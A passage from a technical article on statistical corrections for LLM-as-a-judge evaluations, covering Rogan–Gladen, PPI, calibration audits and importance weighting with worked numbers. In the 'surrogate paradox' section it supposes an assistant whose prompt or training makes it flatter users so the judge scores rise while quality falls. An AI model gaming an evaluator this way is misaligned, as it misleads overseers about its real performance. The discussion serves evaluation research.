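Because the formula divides by J, it magnifies errors in the numerator. An error of 0.02 in the pass rate changes the estimate by about 0.03 when J is 0.6, but by 0.2 when J is 0.1. Errors in the sensitivity and specificity also change J. Suppose the true values of both are 0.55 and the pass rate is 0.5, so the true share of good responses is 50 per cent. With 125 bad responses labelled, the estimated specificity has a standard error of about 0.045. A specificity estimate of 0.50 would lower the corrected share to 0, and an estimate of 0.60 would raise it to 67 per cent.

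Real judges can be this weak. Landesberg and Narayan report an average J of 0.41 for judging which of two chat responses people prefer, but only 0.05 for judging whether code is correct.

### An interval for the corrected share

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the correction to language-model judges and give it a confidence interval. The variance of the estimate is approximately

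[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of responses with only a verdict, m₀ the number of labelled bad responses and m₁ the number of labelled good ones. The first term covers the pass rate, and the other two cover the specificity and sensitivity.

To stabilise the interval in small samples, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the count used to estimate the pass rate. They also shift the interval's centre slightly and cut off any part below 0 or above 1. They tested the interval on simulated data with 1,000 verdicts, 200 labels and the 0.9/0.7 judge. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 values of θ, coverage stayed close to 95 per cent. On win rates for six chat models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini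 as the judge, coverage was between 95 and 99 per cent.

Suppose the invented team has verdicts from the 0.9/0.7 judge for its 5,000 responses and expert labels for 250 of them, and the experts rated half of those 250 as good. The formula gives a standard error of 0.043. Averaging the 250 labels and ignoring the judge would give 0.032, so the correction produces a wider interval than the labels alone.

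### Splitting the labels between good and bad responses

The interval can be narrower if the team chooses how many good and bad responses to label. Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of perhaps ten of each, which gives rough values for the sensitivity and specificity. They then choose

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)] × m₁.

The rule allots more labels to the kind of response the judge gets wrong more often, and to bad responses when the pass rate is low. In the team's case, it allots 134 labels to bad responses and 116 to good ones, and the standard error is almost the same as with an even split. If only 10 per cent of the responses were good, it would allot 189 labels to bad responses and 61 to good ones, and the standard error would be 0.052, compared with 0.063 for an even split.

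The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows which responses are good until an expert has rated them. It suits a team that already has rated responses or can write answers it knows to be wrong. Using the judge's verdict to choose which responses to label would distort the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. If the team labelled only the responses the judge passed, for example, it would estimate sensitivity at 100 per cent and specificity at zero.

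### When the correction beats human labels alone

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If verdicts are unlimited and sensitivity equals specificity, both must exceed about 0.854. At 0.9, the judge is more precise only if the true share of good responses is between 17 and 83 per cent.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between responses, GPT-4.1-mini met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Whether a judge meets the condition therefore depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the judge.

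The correction can also make a ranking worse. When GPT-4.1 judged six models, its raw verdicts ranked all six correctly in 86 per cent of random splits of the data. With a tenth of the data labelled, the corrected win rates did so in only 46 per cent. When 40 per cent was labelled, the corrected rates did better than the raw ones, ranking all six correctly in 75 per cent of splits compared with 61 per cent. The correction helped two weaker rankers, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, even with a tenth labelled. It raised the share of correct rankings from 0 to 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 7 to 40 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

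However, a team with a random labelled sample can use both its labels and the judge to estimate θ. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate sensitivity and specificity. It leaves out the share labelled good, which is already an unbiased estimate of θ.

### What each label does to the estimate

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues compare the methods through their influence functions. The table shows the influence of a labelled response on each estimate in the team's example. Dividing an entry by 250 gives approximately how far the response moves the estimate up or down.

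| Labelled response | Share of labels | Rogan–Gladen | PPI with raw verdicts | Efficient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, passed | 45% | −0.17 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Good, failed | 5% | +1.50 | +1.10 | +0.88 |
| Bad, passed | 15% | −1.17 | −0.90 | −0.75 |
| Bad, failed | 35% | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.13 |

The efficient method compares each label with the average label for that verdict, whereas Rogan–Gladen compares each verdict with the average verdict for that label, then divides by J. A labeled good response that the judge passes therefore lowers the Rogan–Gladen estimate, because it raises the estimated sensitivity, and with a higher sensitivity it takes fewer good responses to produce the same pass rate.

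Larger pushes mean more variance. For the team's 250 labels and 5,000 verdicts, the results are:

| Method | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.032 | ±0.062 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.043 | ±0.083 |
| PPI with raw verdicts | 0.028 | ±0.056 |
| Efficient method | 0.025 | ±0.050 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI with raw verdicts has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also show that the augmented estimator, PPI++ with the best weight, and maximum likelihood are equally efficient for verdicts. Maximum likelihood finds the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed data most probable. PPI++ loses no efficiency by fitting a straight line, because a verdict has only two values.

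Their variance formula for maximum likelihood equals the variance of a weighted average of the Rogan–Gladen estimate and the share of good responses in the labelled sample, with more weight on the more precise of the two. In the team's case, the labelled share gets 64 per cent of the weight and Rogan–Gladen gets 36 per cent. So the verdicts improve the estimate, provided the team also uses the information in its own labels.

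### Simulations and a test on win rates

Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 responses, of which between 10 and 90 per cent were good. They set the judge's sensitivity and specificity each to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and labelled 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the responses at random. They repeated each setting 1,000 times and calculated 90 per cent intervals.

All the corrected methods had coverage close to or above 90 per cent. PPI++ and the augmented estimator had the narrowest intervals, typically 35 to 55 per cent narrower than ordinary PPI's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from these two methods. Rogan–Gladen intervals also contained the true value too often when labels were scarce. With 20 labels, the estimate of sensitivity can depend on about three good responses, and its typical error is then around 0.3.

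The researchers next used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, and Claude's true win rates were 52, 50 and 45 per cent respectively. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs of responses. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers treated a random tenth of the votes as labels and hid the rest. The estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46.

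| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | From 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| PPI++, augmented estimator, maximum likelihood | Near 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |

An interval 0.76 wide barely narrows down a win rate. But the best methods were also unimpressive here. Each used 41 to 49 labels, and an ordinary 90 per cent interval from that many votes, without a judge, would be about 0.25 wide. With such weak judges and so few labels, the experiment shows that the efficient methods did far less harm than Rogan–Gladen, but it doesn't show that they improved on the votes alone.

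### Scores against verdicts on 9,999 pairs

When a judge gives scores, a team can still use Rogan–Gladen by counting any score above a threshold as a pass. Landesberg and Narayan used 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena to compare this with calibrating the scores themselves. People preferred the first response in 50.5 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and both methods used the same number of labels. The table gives averages over three target policies, called verbose, terse and contrarian.

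| Method | Typical error | Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 0.004 | 96.4% | ±0.015 |
| Rogan–Gladen, threshold 0.5 | 0.063 | 95.6% | ±0.135 |
| Rogan–Gladen, threshold 0.6 | 0.061 | 98.9% | ±0.136 |

Both methods had good coverage, but calibrated scores were far more precise. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the difference in precision to division by J and to the information that a threshold discards. With a threshold of 0.6, a score of 0.61 counts the same as a score of 0.99, even if people prefer the first response much more often at 0.99.

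The paper compares its own method with a rival, though it takes some care to be fair. It reports the best of five thresholds, and it uses human preferences because verdicts work much better there than on code. Even so, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper reports intervals nine times narrower in one place, which matches the table, and 13 times better sample efficiency in another. If sample efficiency means the number of labels needed for equal precision, intervals nine times narrower would imply a factor of about 81 (nine squared).

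A ninefold difference is also more than theory predicts. If J is 0.41 and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, the scores would have to account for about 94 per cent of the variance in people's preferences to make the intervals nine times narrower. A judge that good would have a much higher J. The averages may include some policies or label budgets for which the denominator was close to zero, which would produce a few very wide intervals and raise the Rogan–Gladen figure a lot. The error of 0.004 is also oddly small for a margin of 0.015, because errors of that size would leave the truth inside almost every interval. In a related run, the error was 0.009 with calibrated scores and 0.032 with Rogan–Gladen, a much smaller advantage for calibrated scores.

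Using several grades instead of two also keeps more information. Lee and colleagues extend the correction to several grades by estimating how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. They simulated 1,000 papers with six possible recommendations and a judge that avoided the extremes. The judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved one, and the correction, using 200 labels, reduced the count to 265. But six grades involve 30 separate error rates, and the corrected count varied about five times as much between repetitions as the raw count.

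### When the share of good responses changes

These precision comparisons all assume that the labelled responses are a random sample of the ones the team wants to evaluate, but often they aren't. A team may include extra failures in its labelled set to study the judge's mistakes, then use the same set for months while its assistant improves.

Suppose 70 of 100 labelled responses are good, but only half of the new responses are. The 0.9/0.7 judge passes 63 of the 70 good labelled responses and 9 of the 30 bad ones. So 63 of the 72 labelled responses it passes are good (87.5 per cent), as are 7 of the 28 it fails (25 per cent). A calibration function fitted to this set therefore predicts 0.875 for a pass and 0.25 for a failure. The judge passes 60 per cent of the new responses, so the mean prediction is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.625, but the true share of good responses is 0.5.

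Adding a mean residual from the same labelled set doesn't help, because the predictions are right on average for that set. The Rogan–Gladen formula needs only the sensitivity, which is still 63/70 = 0.9, and the specificity, which is still 21/30 = 0.7. It gives 0.5.

The difference comes from what each method conditions on. Calibration uses the chance that a response is good *given the judge's verdict*, which depends on both the judge and how common good responses are. Similarly, a positive medical test is less likely to mean disease in a population where the disease is rare. Rogan–Gladen uses the chance of each verdict *given that the response is good or bad*, which depends only on how the judge rates each kind.

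For labels of 0 and 1, the size of the error has an exact form, as long as the judge treats good and bad responses as before and f gives the average label at each score:

error = (share good in the labelled set − share good in the new set) × (1 − R²),

with R² measured in the labelled set. In the example, R² is 0.375 and the error is 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125. A calibrated judge with little predictive power therefore mostly reproduces whatever share of good responses its labelled set happened to have.

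Landesberg and Narayan tested this weakness in their own method. They varied the share of labelled pairs in which people preferred the first response, while keeping it at about 51 per cent in the test set. When the labelled share was 30 per cent, the estimate from calibrated scores was 0.14 too low, and when it was 70 per cent, the estimate was 0.14 too high. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007 in either direction. They call this a genuine advantage of Rogan–Gladen, and it is a large one, since 0.14 is about nine times the margin on their own intervals.

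By the formula, errors of 0.14 imply an R² of about 0.3 for the scores. Thresholded verdicts with a J of 0.41 would have an R² of about 0.17, so the threshold discarded nearly half of the explained variance. With these values and the same labels, calibrated scores should give intervals about 2.5 to 3 times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's. This is close to the difference Chen and colleagues found on win rates and much less than ninefold.

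Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. They kept the true share in the test data at 50 per cent and varied it from 25 to 75 per cent in the labelled data. PPI, calibration and the plain average of the labels were all biased whenever the two shares differed, but Rogan–Gladen was not.

This robustness also holds without a threshold. If good responses score 0.8 on average, bad ones score 0.5 and the new responses average 0.65, then half of the new responses are good, by the same reasoning as before. So a team can condition on the true label without thresholding the scores.

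The correction depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. Lee and colleagues held them constant in their simulation, and varying the mix of labelled pairs in a fixed data set also keeps them roughly constant. In practice, the rates can change along with the share of good responses. If an assistant improves, its remaining bad responses may be near misses that the judge passes more often. The old specificity is then too high, and so is the corrected share of good responses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length or style could also change the rates, and suggest estimating them separately for short and long responses.

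### What labels from the new responses add

Labeling a random sample of the new responses removes the problem for calibrated scores and makes the more efficient methods unbiased too. Chen and colleagues assume this design and leave changes in the share of good responses to later work. Much of the apparent conflict between the papers comes from whether they use this design.

The team doesn't have to discard its old labels either. Suppose it has 250 old labels, 70 per cent of which are "good", and experts label 50 randomly chosen new responses. The team can keep the old calibration function and calculate the mean residual from only the 50 new labels. That residual will be about −0.125, which lowers the estimate from 0.625 to 0.5, with a standard error of 0.056. Rogan–Gladen with the 250 old labels has a slightly smaller standard error, 0.049, but is right only if the judge's error rates haven't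 changed. If they haven't, a weighted average of the two estimates would have a standard error of about 0.037.

The team can also use the new labels as a weak check on those error rates. About 25 of the 50 responses would be good and 25 bad, so the new estimates of sensitivity and specificity would have standard errors of about 0.06 and 0.09. The team could easily miss a fall in specificity from 0.7 to 0.6, which would make the Rogan–Gladen estimate about 0.08 too high.

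## Does a calibration learned on one policy hold for another?

Suppose the hypothetical team writes a new system prompt and runs the assistant on the same 5,000 user prompts. The judge can score the new responses, but all 250 expert labels are for the old policy's responses. The team wants to apply its old calibration function, f, to the new scores. This gives the right mean outcome only if f has a mean residual of zero on the new policy's responses, a condition called *transport*.

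### How the relation can change while the prompts stay the same

Under the old policy, responses with a score of 0.85 had an average label of 0.75. Suppose two thirds of them were concise, with an average label of 0.80, and the rest were padded, with an average of 0.65. The new system prompt makes the assistant wordier, so only a third of its responses with that score are concise. The average label at 0.85 falls to 0.70, but f still predicts 0.75.

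A new policy changes the responses, while the users' requests, the judge and the experts stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish this from distribution shift, in which the requests change. A team that monitors only the requests would miss a change in the responses.

A calibration function that also used length could predict 0.80 for concise responses and 0.65 for padded ones, and would be right for both policies. But this works only for features the team records. A friendlier tone or more confident wording can raise a score in the same way, and the judge may also give higher scores to responses written by its own model.

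Transport can also fail when the judge has no such preferences. The previous section showed that, with right-or-wrong labels, a weak judge's calibrated verdicts mostly reproduce the share of good responses in the labelled set, and something similar happens with graded labels. Suppose the judge's score is the true label plus random error, and R² is 0.4. If the new policy's labels are 0.10 higher on average, its scores are too. But because most of the variation in scores is error, f shrinks this difference and raises its mean prediction by only 0.04, which leaves a mean residual of +0.06. A calibration function understates real differences between policies more when the judge is weaker.

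### A surrogate paradox

The estimated difference between two policies can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the new system prompt makes the assistant flatter its users, and this raises the judge's score by 0.2 regardless of the response's quality.

| Judge score | Share of old responses | Their average label | Share of new responses | Their average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 | 10% | 0.4 |
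| 0.7 | 30% | 0.7 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.9 | 40% | 0.7 |

Within each policy, higher scores go with better labels. But from the old policy to the new one, the mean score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while the mean label falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A calibration function learned on the old policy predicts that the mean label will rise by 0.10, when it actually falls by 0.10. Mixing equal numbers of responses from both policies doesn't reveal the problem either, because the average label in the mixture still rises with the score, from 0.56 to 0.74.

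Medical statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for a treatment that improves a measure that predicts good outcomes but makes the outcomes themselves worse. In the late 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict sudden death. A randomised trial found that patients taking the drugs died more often. With language models, flattery is an obvious risk because it could raise the judge's score while making outcomes worse, especially if the policy was trained to raise that score.

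### What has to stay the same

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules the paradox out. Applied to a judge, it requires that responses with the same score and the same recorded features X (such as length) have the same distribution of labels under both policies. In the table, responses scoring 0.8 have an average label of 0.8 under one policy and 0.6 under the other, so the criterion fails.

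Athey and colleagues (2019) developed the *surrogate index* to estimate long-term effects from short-term measurements. They combine several measurements into one prediction of the outcome, because a set of measurements is more likely to satisfy Prentice's criterion than any one of them alone. For estimating a mean, a weaker condition is enough:

E[Y | S, X] is the same under both policies.

For a calibration to hold under a new policy, only the average label at each score has to match. If the old policy's responses scoring 0.8 all had labels near 0.8, while half of the new policy's responses at that score had labels of 0.6 and half had labels of 1.0, Prentice's criterion would fail because the label distributions differ, but the averages would still agree.

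A surrogate index also has to remain valid outside the data used to fit it. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains this for tests that compare two versions of a product, using a language model in place of the users. The relation between the model's predictions and human outcomes must be the same in the samples with and without human data. Random assignment of users to versions doesn't guarantee this. If the relation differs, even an infinite number of predictions would recover only the effect on the model.

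Transport is weaker still. It requires only

E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0 under the new policy,

so predictions can be too low at some scores and too high at others if the errors cancel. Because it involves a single average, a team can test it with relatively few labels.

### The audit

For the new policy π′, the identity from the first section becomes

V(π′) − E[f(S)] = E[Y − f(S)],

with every average taken over the new policy's responses. The mean residual is exactly the error in the calibrated mean. Landesberg and Narayan therefore propose an *audit* of each new policy:

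1. Choose 50 to 200 of its responses at random and label them.
2. Subtract f's prediction from each label.
3. Divide the mean residual by its standard error. If the result is beyond about ±2, the calibration fails.

Suppose 100 labels give a mean residual of −0.05 and a residual standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is then 0.02, and the ratio of the mean residual to its standard error is −2.5. The calibration fails, and the 95 per cent interval for its bias is −0.09 to −0.01. Cross-fitting is unnecessary because f was not fitted to these labels.

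This test treats f as fixed, so it checks whether this particular function gives the right mean for the new policy, which is not quite the same as checking whether the relation between score and label has changed. A function fitted to only 250 labels may be slightly wrong on average even for the old policy, and would be wrong by the same amount for an identical copy of that policy. To test for a real change, the team has to include the uncertainty from fitting f, as Landesberg and Narayan recommend. If that adds a standard error of 0.012, the ratio in the example changes from −2.5 to −2.1.

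If the policy passes the audit, Landesberg and Narayan reuse f. If it fails, they refit f with labels from the new policy, rely on those labels alone, or report at most the policy's rank, not its absolute value. They also let teams postpone the audit when they only want a ranking. This is risky because a ranking can reverse whenever the two policies' mean residuals differ by more than their predicted means do.

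A team without labels from the new policy can at least report how large a bias would change its conclusion. *CJE*, the current documentation for their software, does this for the synthetic comparison in section 4. The candidate leads by 0.038, so a net calibration shift of −0.038 would erase the lead.

### What the audits found

On the Arena benchmark, Landesberg and Narayan learned the calibration from the base policy and audited the other four policies with 25 per cent of responses labelled. They divided the usual 0.05 significance threshold by four because they ran four tests. The clone, premium and parallel universe prompt policies passed, with residuals centred on zero. The unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31.

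The passes are useful evidence, but they come from fairly easy cases. Two of the three policies used the same model as the base policy, the third used a larger model from the same family, and the calibrated policies' means were all close together. The unhelpful policy was bad enough that anyone reading a few of its responses would notice. The benchmark has no policy in between, such as one that is slightly too flattering.

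Landesberg and Narayan write that the unhelpful policy still ranked last, because its corrected value of about 0.48 was well below the others' 0.75 or so. The word "corrected" seems to be a mistake. If 0.48 included the correction of −0.31, the uncorrected estimate would have been 0.79 and the unhelpful policy would have ranked first. More likely, 0.48 is the uncorrected estimate and the true mean is about 0.17. In that case, the calibrated scores reflected slightly less than half of the drop in quality.

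A second experiment used 257 problems from MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. The oracle was whether the code passed a set of unit tests, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, predicted the chance that it would. The calibration was learned on code that GPT-4o wrote with a standard prompt, and 87.4 per cent of that code passed.

| Policy | Pass rate | Difference from calibration policy | Audit |
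|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | −0.002 | Passed |
| GPT-4o, terse prompt | 87.4% | 0 | Passed |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | Failed, residual −0.065 |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.314 | Failed, residual −0.280 |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute GPT-4o-mini's failure to the model judging its own code. Self-preference is possible, but the figures can be explained without it. The residual equals the entire difference in pass rates, so the calibrated scores gave GPT-4o-mini the same mean as GPT-4o. A judge that couldn't recognise correct code would produce this result whoever wrote the code, and the average J for judging code was only 0.05, as noted in the previous section. The same judge also missed about nine tenths of the difference for the buggy policy.

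A test for self-preference would have GPT-4o-mini judge code from another model with a pass rate near 81 per cent. If the residual for that model were also about −0.065, self-preference would not be the cause. The advice to audit any model that judges its own output is sound whatever the cause, since the estimate was wrong.

### What a pass is worth

An audit can pass because the calibration is accurate or because the sample is too small to reveal a bias. The table shows how often the t-test detects a bias when residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, close to the invented team's 0.19.

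| True bias | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11% | 17% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 71% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 94% | >99% | >99% |

A bias of 0.05 is four times the standard error of the team's estimate for its old policy, yet an audit with 50 labels misses it more than half the time. Testing four policies with the stricter threshold lowers the chance of detecting the bias with 50 labels to 23 per cent. If the Arena audits used a quarter of the full set, they had about 1,240 labels per policy, so passing them is much stronger evidence than passing an audit with the recommended 50 to 200 labels.

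In an older release of their software, Landesberg and Narayan suggested checking a reused calibration with 40 to 60 labels. In a sample audit they provided, 48 labels gave a mean error of +0.007, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. The accompanying text read "PASS means your calibration is still valid", but those labels were compatible with a bias of 0.05 in either direction. The current version also has verdicts for inconclusive audits and unchecked policies.

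An *equivalence test* treats the calibration as biased until there is enough evidence otherwise. The team decides how much bias it can tolerate, say 0.05. The calibration passes only if the 90 per cent interval for the mean residual lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05. A calibration with a bias of 0.05 or more passes at most about 5 per cent of the time.

This protection requires more labels. With 50 labels, the interval extends 0.047 to each side, so the mean residual has to be almost exactly zero for the calibration to pass. Even an unbiased calibration would pass only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent with 100 labels and 94 per cent with 200.

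The two tests can also disagree in a large audit. If the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.03, the t-test rejects the calibration because the bias isn't zero, but the equivalence test accepts it because the bias is small. The equivalence test is more useful here, since hardly any calibration will have a bias of exactly zero.

### Errors that cancel in the mean

Suppose f is 0.08 too low for the new policy's short responses and 0.08 too high for its long ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The mean residual is zero, so the policy's estimated mean is right and the calibration should pass. But if users' questions later change so that 80 per cent of the responses are long, the estimate becomes 0.048 too high. Estimates for a group of users who mostly receive long responses would be too high from the start.

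Landesberg and Narayan suggest looking for such errors by sorting the responses into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each. With 200 labels, each group has only 20, and the standard error of its mean residual is about 0.045. A group's bias would have to be roughly 0.125 for the test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. Even if the calibration were perfect, ten separate tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false alarm in about 40 per cent of audits. A team that cares about particular groups should choose them in advance and label enough responses from each.

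Another check needs no labels from the new policy. It measures the share of the new policy's scores that fall outside the range of the labelled scores, where isotonic regression is flat. Landesberg and Narayan withhold absolute values if more than 5 per cent of scores are outside the range and the fitted function is flat at its ends. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, that 5 per cent can add at most 0.05 to the bias. The check wouldn't have caught the flattering assistant, because its scores were all inside the range.

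### Adding the residual back

The audit also measures the bias, so the team can correct for it by adding the mean residual to the mean prediction for the new policy. This is the augmented estimator again, with f learned on the old policy. By the proof in section 3, it is right on average whether or not the calibration holds for the new policy, as long as the team chose the audited responses at random.

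Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but recommend withholding absolute values by default after a failed audit, because the correction fixes only the mean. A team that wants the mean outcome does not need that caution, but the correction would be inadequate for claims about individual responses or particular groups.

Correcting only after a failed audit is worse than always correcting. Suppose the true bias is 0.05 and the team labels 50 responses. The audit would pass 58 per cent of the time, and the team would then report the uncorrected estimate with a margin of about ±0.025. That interval would almost never contain the true mean. Always adding the residual gives a wider but accurate margin of ±0.056. Averaging the 50 new labels without the judge would give ±0.069, so the old calibration function still helps despite its bias.

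*CJE* now advises teams with only a few policies to label a random sample from each. For teams with many policies, it suggests pooling the labels and auditing the shared calibration on labels that weren't used to fit it.

### Weighting old responses

In the cases discussed so far, the new policy has written its own responses, whereas off-policy evaluation uses only the old policy's logs. Tang and Wiens explain in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* that in high-stakes fields, running a new policy just to evaluate it is often infeasible. Generating text for offline evaluation, by contrast, is cheap and rarely dangerous, but old logs are still useful when they contain outcomes from real users, such as renewals, that a team can't recreate offline.

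The method gives each logged response an *importance weight*,

W = π′(a | x) / π(a | x),

which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The old policy writes A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the new policy writes A 40 per cent and B 60 per cent. A gets a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 3. If their labels are 0.5 and 0.9, the weighted average of the old policy's labels is

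0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.74,

which is the new policy's true mean.

Weighting actual labels in this way doesn't require transport, because a response has the same expected label whichever policy produced it. Weighting calibrated scores requires transport because it estimates the new policy's mean prediction, E[f(S)], which can differ from its mean label. A team with 5,000 logged scores and 250 labels therefore has to rely on transport or use only the 250 labels.

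The weights also become extreme for longer texts. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 200 tokens is 5 per cent more likely under the new policy, the response gets a weight of about 17,000, and if each is 5 per cent less likely, it gets about 0.00004. On the Arena benchmark, the raw weights ranged from about 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10².

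### Effective sample size

When a few responses have most of the weight, the others hardly affect the estimate. The *effective sample size* measures this:

ESS = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ².

With 100 responses, the effective sample size is 100 if the weights are equal and 1 if a single response has all the weight. In the example with responses A and B, it is half the actual sample size.

Landesberg and Narayan tried to stabilise the weights by making them depend only on the judge's score. They reasoned that if the score captures everything about a response that affects its label, only the difference between the two policies' score distributions matters. They used isotonic regression to fit a rising and a falling function of the score to the raw weights, then mixed these with a constant weight of 1 in the proportions that minimised the estimate's variance.

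| Policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised | Coverage of typical responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Parallel universe prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

For the three changed policies, stabilisation raised the effective sample size from below 1 per cent to above 80 per cent. But the resulting estimates ranked only 47 per cent of policy pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They identified the best of the five policies 19 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Calibrated scores on fresh responses ranked 92 to 94 per cent of pairs correctly.

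Effective sample size measures how even the weights are, not whether they are correct. If every weight were 1, the effective sample size would be 100 per cent, but the estimate for every new policy would be the base policy's mean. The stabilised weights may have come close to this. Their typical error, which excludes the unhelpful policy, was 0.025, almost as small as the 0.022 from fresh responses, but a method that gave every policy roughly the base policy's mean would also have a small error on policies with similar means, and it would be useless for ranking them.

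### Coverage of typical responses

No weighting scheme can recover information about responses that are missing from the logs. If the old policy never writes poems and the new one often does, the logs contain no evidence of how good the new policy's poems are.

Landesberg and Narayan measure this by defining a set of *typical responses* for each new policy. They calculate how surprising a response's tokens are on average under that policy, and set the cutoff so that 90 per cent of the policy's own responses count as typical. Coverage is the share of the old policy's logged responses that count as typical for the new one. It was between 19 and 49 per cent for the changed policies, and they advise against relying on weighted logs when it is below 70 per cent.

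They also derive a lower limit for the standard error of a weighted estimate:

standard error ≥ (σ/√n) × (0.9/√coverage) × mismatch.

The mismatch term is 1 when the two policies distribute probability the same way within the typical set, and grows as they differ. For the changed policies, the coverage term is 1.3 to 2.1, while the paper's combined factors for coverage and mismatch range from 24 to 61, so most of the combined factor comes from mismatch. The parallel universe prompt had the best coverage of the three but the largest combined factor, 61.

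The lower limit is also less informative than it looks, because σ is the smallest standard deviation, among typical responses, of repeated labels for the same response. Nobody measured σ for GPT-5 on the Arena responses. If the oracle always gave the same response the same label, σ and the lower limit would both be zero, but the weighted estimate could still be very noisy.

### Unreliable probabilities or too little overlap

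The weights can fail because the measured probabilities are wrong or because the two policies write very different responses. Landesberg and Narayan measured the probabilities with *teacher forcing*, which means feeding an existing response to a model and recording how likely the model was to produce each token.

The clone isolates the measurement error because it has the same model and instructions as the base policy. Every weight should therefore be 1 and the effective sample size 100 per cent, but with raw weights the effective sample size was 26 per cent. The clone's coverage should have been 90 per cent by definition, but was 80 per cent. Landesberg and Narayan suspect rounding errors, randomness in the provider's service and differences in how the text was split into tokens. If the errors in the log weights were normally distributed, an effective sample size of 26 per cent would mean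 that individual weights were typically wrong by a factor of about three.

A simulation with exact weights isolates the effect of too little overlap. It used sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. For the medium and large policy changes, coverage fell from above 80 per cent at 25 tokens to below 1 per cent at 400, and the weighted estimate's typical error grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. With fresh responses, the error stayed near 0.01 at every length. The simulated tokens were much simpler than real text, but the result shows that perfect probabilities wouldn't make the weighted estimate reliable when responses are long and the policies differ appreciably.

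Landesberg and Narayan write that they can't cleanly separate the two causes on the Arena benchmark, but the clone allows a rough comparison. Measurement error reduced the clone's effective sample size to about a quarter, while the effective sample sizes of the changed policies fell to less than a hundredth. If the probabilities were equally unreliable for every policy, most of the additional loss came from real differences between the policies. But the premium policy is a different model, so its probabilities may have been less reliable than the clone's. Recording exact probabilities when the responses are first generated, on a system the researchers control, would help separate the two causes.

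Combining weighted logs with fresh responses didn't help either. The combination ordered 94.1 per cent of policy pairs correctly, compared with 94.4 per cent for fresh responses alone. Weighting may still work for short outputs, such as a choice among a few tools, or for nearly identical policies. An earlier release from Landesberg and Narayan included weighting, with a warning to use it only when necessary and when the overlap looked good. *CJE* now directs anyone who needs it to a frozen older version of the package.

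## How many labels are needed, and what do the judge's scores save?

The invented team chose the numbers of labels (250) and scores (5,000) arbitrarily. If one budget pays for both, a different mix might give a smaller standard error for the same money. The best mix depends on how well the judge predicts the labels and how much cheaper a score is than a label.

### The best ratio of labels to scores

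Section 3 gave the variance of the augmented estimate as σ²[R²/n + (1 − R²)/m]. Suppose a score costs c_S and a label costs c_Y. An extra dollar spent on scores lowers the variance by σ²R²/(c_S n²), and an extra dollar spent on labels lowers it by σ²(1 − R²)/(c_Y m²). At the best mix these two amounts are equal, because otherwise the team could gain by moving money from one to the other. Setting them equal gives

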